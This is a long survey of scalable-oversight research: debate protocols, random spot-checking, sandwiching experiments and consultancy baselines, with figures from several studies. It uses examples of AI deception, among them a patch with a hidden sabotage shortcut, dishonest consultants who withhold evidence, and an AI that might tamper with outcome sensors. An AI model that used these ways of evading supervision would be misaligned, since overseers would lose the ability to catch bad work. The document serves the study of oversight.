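
Prover-estimator debate still follows a short path through a large argument, but it no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The proposer is a prover called Alice, and the critic is an estimator called Bob, who only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
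3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. If these imply a different figure for the claim that Alice split, she gains if she predicted the right direction and loses if she predicted the wrong one.
4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat the process. At the bottom, human judgment settles the last claim and shows how far off Bob was.

Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she repeats the trick one level down, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice can gain much only by finding a claim where Bob's estimate is badly wrong, and in an obfuscated argument she cannot find one either.

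This makes an honest Alice's task harder. Suppose her conclusion is true and depends on ten sub-claims, all of them true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he does not know which. Each of his ten probabilities is then only slightly wrong, but if one sub-claim is false, the conclusion is certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, and they measure stability with a number ρ (rho), which is smaller for more stable arguments. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors coincide. For ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10.

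An honest Alice who knows the answers to all her sub-claims and has a stable argument can expect a positive reward against any Bob. If her argument is sound but unstable, she may lose, so the protocol rejects some good proposals to avoid accepting bad ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found the error and fixed it, and the paper was revised in July 2026.

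The protection against a dishonest Alice is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. It also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For each strategy Alice might commit to, some Bob can stop her from gaining by lying, but different strategies may require different Bobs. The computation Bob needs is Alice's multiplied by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That term is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice must split each claim into only a few sub-claims.

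The proof also gives no practical way to find this Bob in training. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers to the sub-claims, and getting those would take an exponential amount of computation.

### An attempt to train the players

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alice and Bob both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two stronger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge instead of a human.

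Bob's training used the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 or 0), on every sub-claim that the judge models had labelled. This gave Bob more help than the theory does, since the protocol uses human judgment only for the last claim. Alice's training rewarded her for finding sub-claims that Bob got wrong and for splits that led to correct answers.

Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate with the trained three-billion-parameter model, his probabilities stayed near 50%, although he could read the passage. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behavior hardly changed from the original model's. Her sub-claims often had little to do with the claim above them. Guan and Hou think these failures made each other worse: poor sub-claims made the judge models' verdicts noisier,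 which gave Bob worse data and Alice a weaker signal. An eight-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds and did no better.

Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, not just a matter of scale, because a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training does not reach. That is possible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and Alice barely changed in training, so the results cannot show how a well-trained Alice would play. The experiment also did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou themselves say that their results do not refute the theory. Their most useful finding may be that Alice could not split a claim into relevant parts, since prover-estimator debate cannot work without that skill.

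### Catching a lie by random checks

A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives Bob an easier job. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in them, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that one. A human judges the final sub-claim.

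Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. She says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of finding a false claim.

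Suppose each paper's correctness depends on another 99 sub-claims with the same two-thirds majority, and each of those on 99 more. At depth 3, one run leads to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom, but the chance that 191 independent runs all miss a false one is at most (63/64)¹⁹¹, or just under 5%. Judging those 191 runs at two minutes each would still take the supervisor more than six hours.

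The general measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ, and it also measures stability in prover-estimator debate. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 supporting papers a weight of 1/17. Overturning the majority takes at least 17 of them, so every such set weighs at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or just under 4. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims form one of these sets, so his pick is false with probability at least 1/ρ.

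The saving depends heavily on Alice's margin. The table applies the same calculation to trees of depth 3 with 99 sub-claims in every split.

| What Alice claims at each level | ρ | Minimum chance that one run reaches a lie | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | about 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
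| All 99 are true, and all are necessary | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the last case, checking every claim once would take less work. Because Bob can reject sensitive arguments, Alice can't hide a lie in one.

This protocol covers the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds in the worst case, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both players. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a low-sensitivity argument and knows the answers to its sub-claims. An honest Bob can catch any false answer with high probability by repeating the debate enough times, whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with a dominant strategy than with a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is plausible but needs to be tested experimentally.

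### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose an honest Bob and the judge act as one checker that sees Alice's whole tree of claims and looks up the truth of m claims at the bottom. If Alice's conclusion is true, there is always a set of bottom claims that would make it false if reversed, and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of looking up any claim in that set, where d is the depth of the tree. If it looks up none of them, the true case and the altered case look identical, so it gives the same verdict on both.

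To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, the checker must look up at least 0.9 × ρᵈ claims, which is 58 for ρ = 4 and depth 3. The 191 runs are therefore at most about 3.3 times the minimum, and no method of choosing claims could reduce the number to five or six.

The bound counts the claims that Bob looks up as well as those that reach the judge, so it does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may check a single claim but Bob has to read all 970,299. The bound also assumes that the bottom claims are all different and that human judgment is a black box, meaning the AIs can ask people for answers but cannot inspect how they arrive at them. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way would help.

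Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether such problems need a second debater, objecting that debate relies on two equally capable AIs, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single AI can prove its answer to a much weaker judge if changing a small fraction of the human judgments would not change the answer. The judge can then spot-check a few of those judgments. They also cite a proof that no single-AI method can do this for every computation, because the judge must check everything when the result depends on every answer. So the second debater may be least necessary where random checking works best.

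### Is a real patch this stable?

The argument for a patch like this one is usually too sensitive. "This patch makes the filter faster and changes nothing else" is true only if no part of the patch changes the filter's verdicts. If the proposer splits the 2,000 lines into 50 blocks of 40, and then each block into single lines, a random path reaches the line with the 500-character shortcut one time in 2,000. With a low limit on ρ, the critic could reject the argument as too sensitive even if the patch were perfect. Rejecting it is safe, but the company would never get a faster filter. An ordinary debate works better when the critic can recognise the bad line, as it did in the original example.

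Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting code with many tests, so that the argument for it still holds if any single test is in doubt. This could make the argument stable, but the judge must first accept that a patch is correct if it passes most of the tests. The filter could pass every test and still be wrong if each test document has a different opening, because all the tests would miss the same fault. Checking sub-claims at random cannot fix a bad rule for combining them.

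The proposer could make a weaker claim, for example that the old and new filters agree on nearly all documents. The shortcut mistakenly lets through about one in 2,000 of all documents, so comparing the filters on 6,000 random documents would have about a 95% chance of revealing a difference. A computer could do this without human help, but it would have to run each document in its usual batch, because the fault appears only after the filter has cleared another page with the same opening. The weaker claim would also still be true if a saboteur let through just 50 dangerous documents in a billion.

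Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on exact details and keeping debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. A proof seems a better fit for the filter than debate. Proving that both versions give the same verdicts could take thousands of essential steps, and the proof checker would examine them all. Someone would still have to state precisely what "the same verdicts" means.

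Random checking may work better for a research plan, since the case for the plan can rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. But Barnes and Christiano believe that for many important decisions, every supporting argument is too large to check thoroughly and too fragile to survive a few undetected errors.

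## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts, a model and experts

Proofs about ideal debaters don't show how well an ordinary person can supervise a real model. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to find out before superhuman AI exists. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3's training data included a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough for it to give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text, so it tended to answer as a random internet user would. Someone had to get the better advice out of it, and that person might have less medical knowledge than the model.

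Cotra was interested in tasks that have no simple scoring rule. Wins and losses are enough to train a Go program far beyond human players, but advice, translation and most software have no comparable measure. For such a task, researchers first train a model with feedback from experts to see how well it can do. They then look for a procedure that lets non-experts get the same performance from a model. In one of Cotra's examples, the experts are software engineers and the non-experts cannot program. In another, the experts speak English and French, and the non-experts speak only one of the two and have a dictionary. The non-experts may use other models, divide the work among many people, or have the model explain itself in simpler terms, but they may not use anything from the experts.

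This last rule makes the problem hard. An early commenter gave an 80% chance that no method would solve it across many fields without major conceptual progress. The commenter compared it to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. An owner who also knows the law usually ends up with a better contract, though people have had centuries to close that gap. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem for AI, so nobody knew yet whether it was easy or very hard.

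### Two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to work reliably and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and repeat the process until they can say whether techniques of that kind work, how often they fail and how harmful the failures would be.

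In the data filter example, the inner loop is the afternoon the supervisor spends reviewing the patch, and there is no outer loop. For cases like this, Bowman and colleagues want techniques that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback.

The design also needs a model capable of helping with the task. Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned on a task if it does badly when simply asked, but would do well after a modest intervention, such as a little training on good examples. This definition does not require any intention to deceive, and it would cover GPT-3's medical advice.

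### The 2022 experiment

The first experiment used two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU consists mostly of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of them on specialist subjects that participants knew little about. QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story.

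The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained to be helpful in conversation. Participants could ask it anything, and could press a button to reset the conversation, ask again and compare the answers. On QuALITY the assistant had the full story.

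| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the model alone did at its best, and much higher than people alone. They still scored well below the experts, although the MMLU figure for experts is only a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

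The participants' notes describe their methods. On MMLU, they asked the assistant for facts and definitions before asking which answer was right, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They also asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the assistant between questions, to check whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

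This was a much reduced version of Cotra's proposal. Most importantly, nobody retrained the model, and participants could only talk to it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is almost as good evidence as success with retraining would be, because a developer could later train the model on the participants' answers. I find this less convincing when the wrong answers follow a pattern, since the model would learn the pattern too. An answer key also replaced the experts, which is possible only when questions have clear-cut answers. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not. This probably made little difference, because their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

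The results leave out one participant per task. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, more than the model and the assisted groups. The design only makes sense if the non-experts know less than the model, but excluding people who know more also leaves out cases in which the assistant would not have helped.

The assistant also raised average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. A supervisor who was 99% confident about every patch but wrong about one in five could not safely approve changes to a training run.

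### Judging the assistant or deferring to it

The gain on MMLU might not come from good questioning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. They suspect that many participants answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant said. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the assistant was useless.

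A rough calculation makes it plausible that participants simply copied the assistant when they didn't know the answer. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-choice questions might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they copied the assistant's direct answers instead of guessing, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% that assisted participants scored. This generously assumes that the assistant does equally well on the questions people cannot answer. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives only 72%, below the actual 76.8%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy. QuALITY is therefore better evidence that people can judge an assistant's claims, though participants could also check the assistant's quotations on that task.

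The difference matters because deferring to the model stops helping when the supervisor has no knowledge to add. Recchia and colleagues chose specialist questions on which participants alone scored little better than chance. With assistance, participants got 71% right, while the model alone got 75%.

### Replacing the non-expert with a weaker model

Experiments with people usually take weeks to set up, and a participant may need tens of minutes for one question. Bowman therefore considered artificial sandwiching, in which a deliberately limited language model takes the place of the non-expert, so that researchers can try out a new technique in a few hours. For instance, a small model could judge a debate between two larger ones about exam questions, or a model that can read only short texts could question a model that has read a long one.

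Bowman's main doubt is whether the two models have different goals. If they differ only in ability, the weak model's best strategy is to hand over the task and accept the strong model's answer, and we learn nothing about supervision from the experiment. Debate avoids this problem because the researchers instruct one debater to defend a wrong answer. The shortcut is therefore most informative for adversarial methods, and most debate experiments since then have used it. It is less clear how to test a cooperative method this way. One commenter suggested having a strong chess program sometimes recommend a subtly losing move. The researchers would control how often it did so, and could measure how much bad advice a weaker player can tolerate.

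Even a good artificial sandwiching experiment gives no practice in working with people, and a small model's errors may not resemble those of a tired programmer. Bowman saw such experiments as a way to screen ideas before trying them on people.

The speed has become more valuable now that AIs can run experiments themselves. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* examines whether Claude can, on its own, devise and test better ways for a weak model, again standing in for humans, to supervise a stronger one. The score is the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its supervisor and 1 if it performs as well as it can. A similar calculation for the 2022 experiment, with the experts' accuracy as the upper limit, gives about 0.55 for MMLU and 0.63 for QuALITY.

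### Steering a model that writes software requirements

Multiple-choice questions leave out an important part of Cotra's problem, which is that the supervisor must communicate what they want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* using product requirements documents, which describe what software should do before anyone writes it.

The user begins with a vague request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system divides the task into a tree of small decisions under five headings, including core functions and business rules. For each decision, it asks the user to choose or rank a few options, and the user may reply "don't care" or "don't know". It summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. When no decisions are left, a strong model writes the document.

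To score the result, Zhou and colleagues collected information about real websites, had a language model write a requirements document for each, and treated that document as the user's hidden intention. The score is the share of that document's requirements that the new document satisfies. They compared the method with an ordinary conversation and with coding tools that asked no questions, using 37 cases.

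| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models, but the headline improvement of 54% is a relative increase, from 0.359 to 0.554. With Gemini, an ordinary conversation was worse than no conversation. The tree's gain over the coding tool was only about two points with Claude.

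Zhou and colleagues describe the experiment as a sandwich, but language models filled nearly every role. DeepSeek-R1 played the users and a Qwen model graded the documents. On 272 replies, human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 68% of the time. The simulation was therefore about as good as could be expected, but the task was noisy. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable as simulated users because they would not say "don't care" or "don't know". The grader agreed with two other language models on 87% and 90% of judgments, which does not establish that an expert would agree. Human annotators checked whether the grading criteria were reasonable, and human judges scored some of the finished websites.

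Only one hired non-expert used the system, on ten cases, and worked from requirements that the researchers supplied. The scores rose as the conversation went on, which is encouraging but very weak evidence about people in general.

Zhou and colleagues went further than the 2022 experiment in one respect by training a model on the non-expert's feedback. They rewarded the model that asks the questions for getting fewer "don't care" replies. With GPT-5 writing the documents, the average score rose from 0.616 to 0.629, and to 0.659 when they added a reward from a grader that could see the hidden intention. So most of the improvement depended on information that Cotra's rule would have kept out of training. The users were again simulated, and a model could also avoid "don't care" replies by asking about things that are popular but unimportant.

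A method like this could help with the data filter before the AI writes the patch. The supervisor would say no if asked whether the filter may reuse a verdict for pages that only begin alike. But the AI could still write the 500-character shortcut, by mistake or on purpose, and Zhou and colleagues did not study whether non-experts can check code against the requirements.

### When no expert can grade the result

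All these designs need experts or some other source more reliable than the model, but in many fields the experts' lead is shrinking or gone. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers five datasets of worked solutions, in subjects from medicine to coding, in which experts have confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. Experts were better than the best models at finding flaws on some of these tasks but not all. If a model surpasses every expert in a field, nobody can grade the answers that non-experts reach with its help.

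Bowman and colleagues hope to develop techniques reliable enough that supervisors can eventually do without experts. Cotra argued that if the same tools work in several fields, and for people at several skill levels, there is no particular reason for them to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This seems reasonable for a small step, but a model far ahead of all experts could make kinds of errors that no experiment has included.

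Cotra also suggested checks that don't require experts who outperform the model. Suppose a model picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could give the same tools to analysts and to ordinary people, have each group train a copy of the model, and see whether the copies behave alike. If they do, the analysts' expertise no longer makes a difference, though both groups could be missing the same things. Researchers could also wait a year and see which stocks rose. Cotra accepted using hindsight to test a method but found it frightening as the main way to supervise very capable AIs, which might eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors that record the outcomes.

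Sometimes experts can still grade part of the work. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the example of a cardiologist who may not know what disease a patient has but can rule out heart disease. For a question with *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty, the researchers pick one answer at random and ask a specialist in that answer's field whether it is correct. The specialist usually says no, which eliminates one option.

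Many such replies are enough to estimate a model's accuracy, *A*. A correct model never chooses the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong one chooses it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, then:

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time picks it 10% of the time. Three of the options are wrong, so the model must be wrong 30% of the time and its accuracy is 70%. The same formula would work for answers from a non-expert with an assistant, so specialists could together grade a sandwiching experiment that none of them could grade alone.

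To match the precision of *n* full labels, researchers need *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) partial ones, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. Matching 100 full labels takes about 386 partial ones with four options and 70% accuracy, but 7,100 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked a model to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Full labels put its accuracy at 19%, while partial labels gave 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points. On medical abstracts, where they had more data and fewer categories, the two estimates were close, at 70% and 69%. They also used partial labels to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones.

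No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the replies from known answers, so every "not my field" was correct. The method also needs multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for debugging, where the engineers for each component would say whether a bug comes from their part. But a fault like the filter's can arise from how two parts interact, so every engineer might honestly say no. Even when the method works, it estimates accuracy over many questions and cannot determine whether to accept this patch.

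Researchers can also plant the errors. For some of the *FindTheFlaws* solutions, a model inserted a flaw, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. An engineer could add the 500-character shortcut to a sound patch and see whether a supervisor with an AI critic finds it. The engineer knows where the fault is, so nobody has to be better than the model at programming to grade the verdict. The engineer can also check whether the supervisor rejected the patch for the right reason, which a count of correct verdicts would not show.

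Failure in such a test is more informative than success. If supervisors miss a fifth of the planted faults, the company has good reason not to rely on them to review patches from a stronger AI. If they find every fault, the company has learned only that they can catch the faults its own engineers thought to plant.

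## Debates over a text the judge cannot read

In most debate experiments from 2022 to 2024, the debaters read a short story that the judge could not read. The experiments used QuALITY, the set of reading questions from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, and cut each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Each debater defended one option, and the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

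The judge also needs to know that the quotations are real. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had a program compare every quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and label it verified or unverified. They point out that without this check, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right.

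### Two experiments without a gain

In the first experiments in this series, judges could see the whole story but had only 90 seconds to use it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to defend one answer each in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting passages. The judges were 194 online workers. A writer earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

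On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had considered it the best decoy. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the writers' passages. Accuracy was 71.7% when they had the arguments as well, so the arguments did not improve on the passages alone. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

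One possible reason was that the two arguments never responded to each other. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added written rebuttals, gave judges five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and passages, 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

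Like the supervisor of the data filter, these judges could look at any part of the material but didn't have time to read it all. Ninety seconds also gave the first group very little time to weigh an argument, so the experiments don't rule out a benefit from a proper exchange.

### Skilled people, then persuasive models

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge and let the participants respond to one another. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

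To keep the debaters from quoting the whole story, the researchers charged judges for time. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who continued twice and finished 90% sure of the right answer scored about −0.25. One who finished 90% sure of the wrong answer scored about −3.42. In the end, debaters revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story.

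The table compares these results with those of Khan and colleagues, who used language models as debaters.

| Year | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| 2024 | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 2024 | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

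The ten-point lead in the first row is encouraging, but it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team started running consultancies four months after the first debates. There was no such lead with GPT-4, partly because it lied badly. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the 2024 team had made the models good enough at debating for results to start to show.

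Khan and colleagues did this partly by selecting for persuasiveness. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the most convincing one. The researchers then ranked 20 debaters in a tournament. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the truth, so judges were more accurate with them. In consultancy, the same selection made judges less accurate, because it helped consultants with wrong answers the most.

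The likely explanation is that a consultant can leave things out. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge who hears no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. A programmer who questions an AI about a patch it wrote has the same problem. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote any relevant passage the other debater leaves out.

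### Evidence does more than argument

Khan and colleagues also ran debates with only quotations, only arguments, and both. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate as a judge when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments. This fits the 2022 experiments, in which passages helped but arguments did not. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Extra rounds did not make the model judges more accurate, and human judges did no better when they could question the debaters.

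In these experiments, debate worked mainly as a search for evidence. The search still needs two sides, since judges made more mistakes with Michael's human consultants, even though the consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%) than the debaters did. But the back-and-forth between debaters, which matters so much in the theory, seems to have contributed little. Kenton and colleagues make a similar criticism of QuALITY, and add that people supervising a much stronger AI may have nothing like a quotation checker.

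### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gain also appears when no text is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. The other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and one task that combined text and images, showed the judge everything. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models of different strengths.

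Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Effect of debate, article hidden | Effect of debate, text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No gain | Loss |
| GPT-3.5 | Gain | Small gain |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Gain | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Gain | Loss |

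The two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Together they suggest that debate helps the judge a little or not at all. Judges who could read the article did better than judges who only heard a debate about it. Khan and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 2 did no better on exam questions when it judged a debate between GPT-4 debaters than when it answered alone.

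More persuasive arguments also helped judges less than they had on QuALITY. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mostly on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made no clear difference.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

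Kenton and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is a lack of practice. Developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge debates, so training them as judges might help. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to problems that the judge can see and got more encouraging results.

### A consultant who must be wrong half the time

Debate's lead over consultancy in all these experiments depends on making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so that a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%.

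*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a fairer comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant arguing for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with double consultancy and 56.7% with a single consultant. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5%, 82.2% and 73.5%. Most of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, and the replies added 3.7 points on hard questions and 0.3 on easy ones.

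Michael and colleagues used the 50/50 rule because they meant consultancy to represent the worst case of training a model on human ratings, where the raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns to sound right. In a discussion of the baseline, one of the experimenters also argued that if an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it. Starting from 50% makes it easier to measure what the judge learned from the exchange.

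The discussion was about Fabien Roger's essay *Open consultancy* (2024), which proposes a different baseline. The AI chooses an answer and writes a justification, and its reward is the probability the judge gives that the answer is right. After training, people use whichever answer the AI chooses. If true answers are easier to argue for, the AI gets the most reward by choosing them, even if it is inclined to deceive.

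Roger argues that this can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average, and the judge's reaction to any one argument is mostly chance. A single debate then favors the truth only slightly more often than chance would. But an AI that has learned from thousands of verdicts, and can't predict the judge's random reactions, does best by always choosing the truth.

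This depends on the judge finding true arguments more convincing than false ones when they hear only one side. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study, doubts that a non-expert would. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept either, while a judge who saw both would have to choose. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports his doubt. In the conversations with a single AI studied there, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own view, who are also the people who most need supervision to work.

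Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy without any training, using only those of their existing transcripts in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have given on its own. That answer was right 88% of the time when the article was hidden and 84% of the time on the text-only tasks with nothing hidden. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In "open debate", where one debater defends its own choice and another opposes it, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

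When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. Weaker judges were also more accurate with open consultancy on the other tasks. The first version of these results understated judges' accuracy with open consultancy because of a bug, which Kenton and colleagues found and corrected after Roger questioned the figures. Roger also noted that the experiment does not test the main idea, that an AI trained to be convincing ends up choosing the truth.

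Overall accuracy can be the wrong measure for approving patches. Suppose 90 of an AI's 100 patches are sound. A supervisor who accepts them all is right 90% of the time but lets in all ten bad ones. A supervisor with a critic might catch six of the bad patches but wrongly reject nine good ones, and so be right 87% of the time. The second supervisor is better if a single bad patch can contaminate a training run. When accepting bad patches matters more than overall accuracy, debate looks better than open consultancy, although rejecting nine of every 90 good patches would be a noticeable loss for a company.

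### A patch the supervisor can open but not follow

The hidden-text experiments are encouraging for the original faulty patch, because the critic only has to point to the line with the 500 characters. They also suggest asking the critic for more evidence and less prose.

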